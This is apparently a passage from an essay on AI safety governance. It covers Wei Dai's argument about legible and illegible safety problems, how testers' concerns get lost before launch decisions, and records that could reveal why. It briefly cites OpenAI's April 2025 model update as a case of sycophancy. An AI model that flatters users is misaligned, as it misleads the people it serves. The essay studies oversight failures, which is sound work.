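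Anthropic's doubt about its August estimate didn't reach a distant audience because the people who wrote the public version left it out. They knew about the doubt, so it hadn't been lost in the hierarchy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) conveys degrees of doubt better in its section on misalignment, where headings grade each claim with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Readers may differ about what those phrases mean, but they can see which claims the company is less sure of.

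### Wei Dai on legible and illegible problems

The researcher Wei Dai has argued that a preference for legible problems could make even successful safety research harmful. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which Dai posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

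1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a problem they understand still looks unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while a problem they don't understand is unsolved.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle and brings forward the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.
4. That leaves less time for the illegible problems, so work on highly legible ones has low or even negative value.

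Suppose leaders can see six of ten serious problems and will launch once those six are solved. Researchers who solve the six quickly bring forward a launch with four problems left, while those who make one of the other four understandable give leaders a reason to wait. Dai acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree.

The first premise is the weakest. Leaders may understand a danger and launch anyway because a competitor is close behind. Anthropic makes nearly the same argument in its policy, warning that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The April 2025 update also fits the premise poorly. OpenAI's staff already understood sycophancy but lacked legible evidence that this version had the problem. Dai's argument is about problems leaders can't understand, while testers usually struggle to prove that a fault everyone could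 understand is present.

In other replies on LessWrong, one reader complained about the lack of concrete examples. Another largely agreed with Dai but wasn't much worried that progress on legible problems would give people unfounded confidence. A third asked how legible the underlying problem is, since people consider a problem in their decisions only if it is legible. The answer was that this may be the most important illegible problem, because leaders probably don't realize they shouldn't base decisions only on the problems they can understand.

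Dai later listed specific cases in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while accepting safety constraints. Dai ends the list by expressing some hopelessness about explaining all of them to the people who matter, and suggests that future AI advisors might do better. Many of the problems are philosophical, so no tester could flag them in a new model, and a company that acted on everything its testers reported would still miss them.

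### Records that would separate the explanations

Companies could test the four explanations with records that are cheap to keep. For each version of a model, including those it never releases, a company would write down:

- who was uneasy, what they said and when, before they saw the metrics;
- how many layers separated them from the person who decided;
- whether the launch paper mentioned the concern, and in whose words;
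- whether the version had a serious fault, according to someone who hadn't seen the flag.

If concerns disappear from launch papers even when the tester and the decider are on the same team, people have stopped noticing them. If concerns appear in the first summary but not the third, they are getting lost as summaries pass up the hierarchy. The outcomes would show whether the concerns deserved attention, though a concern that led to a repair may look like a false alarm because the released version is sound.

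The effect of distance between tester and decision-maker is hard to study because senior people may receive only the disputed flags, which could be weaker. A company could compare flags from the same tester, as Liberti and Mian did with loan officers, or randomly assign whether the decision-maker reads a summary or hears from the tester directly.

Distrust would be the hardest explanation to find evidence for, because an official who launches a model for fear of having to defend a delay is unlikely to write that down. One way to test it is to compare public releases with decisions to use a model only inside the company. If companies use numbers mainly to justify themselves to outsiders, numbers should matter less in decisions that outsiders aren't watching.

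Someone independent would have to check all this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's risk reports but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting. METR's work at Anthropic, which included employee surveys and about 15 interviews, shows that an outsider can get much closer access. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up competitors. Counts of flags and faults would reveal little such information, but they would give anyone suing the company a dated list of the warnings it had ignored, so its lawyers have a strong reason to prefer that nobody keep such counts.
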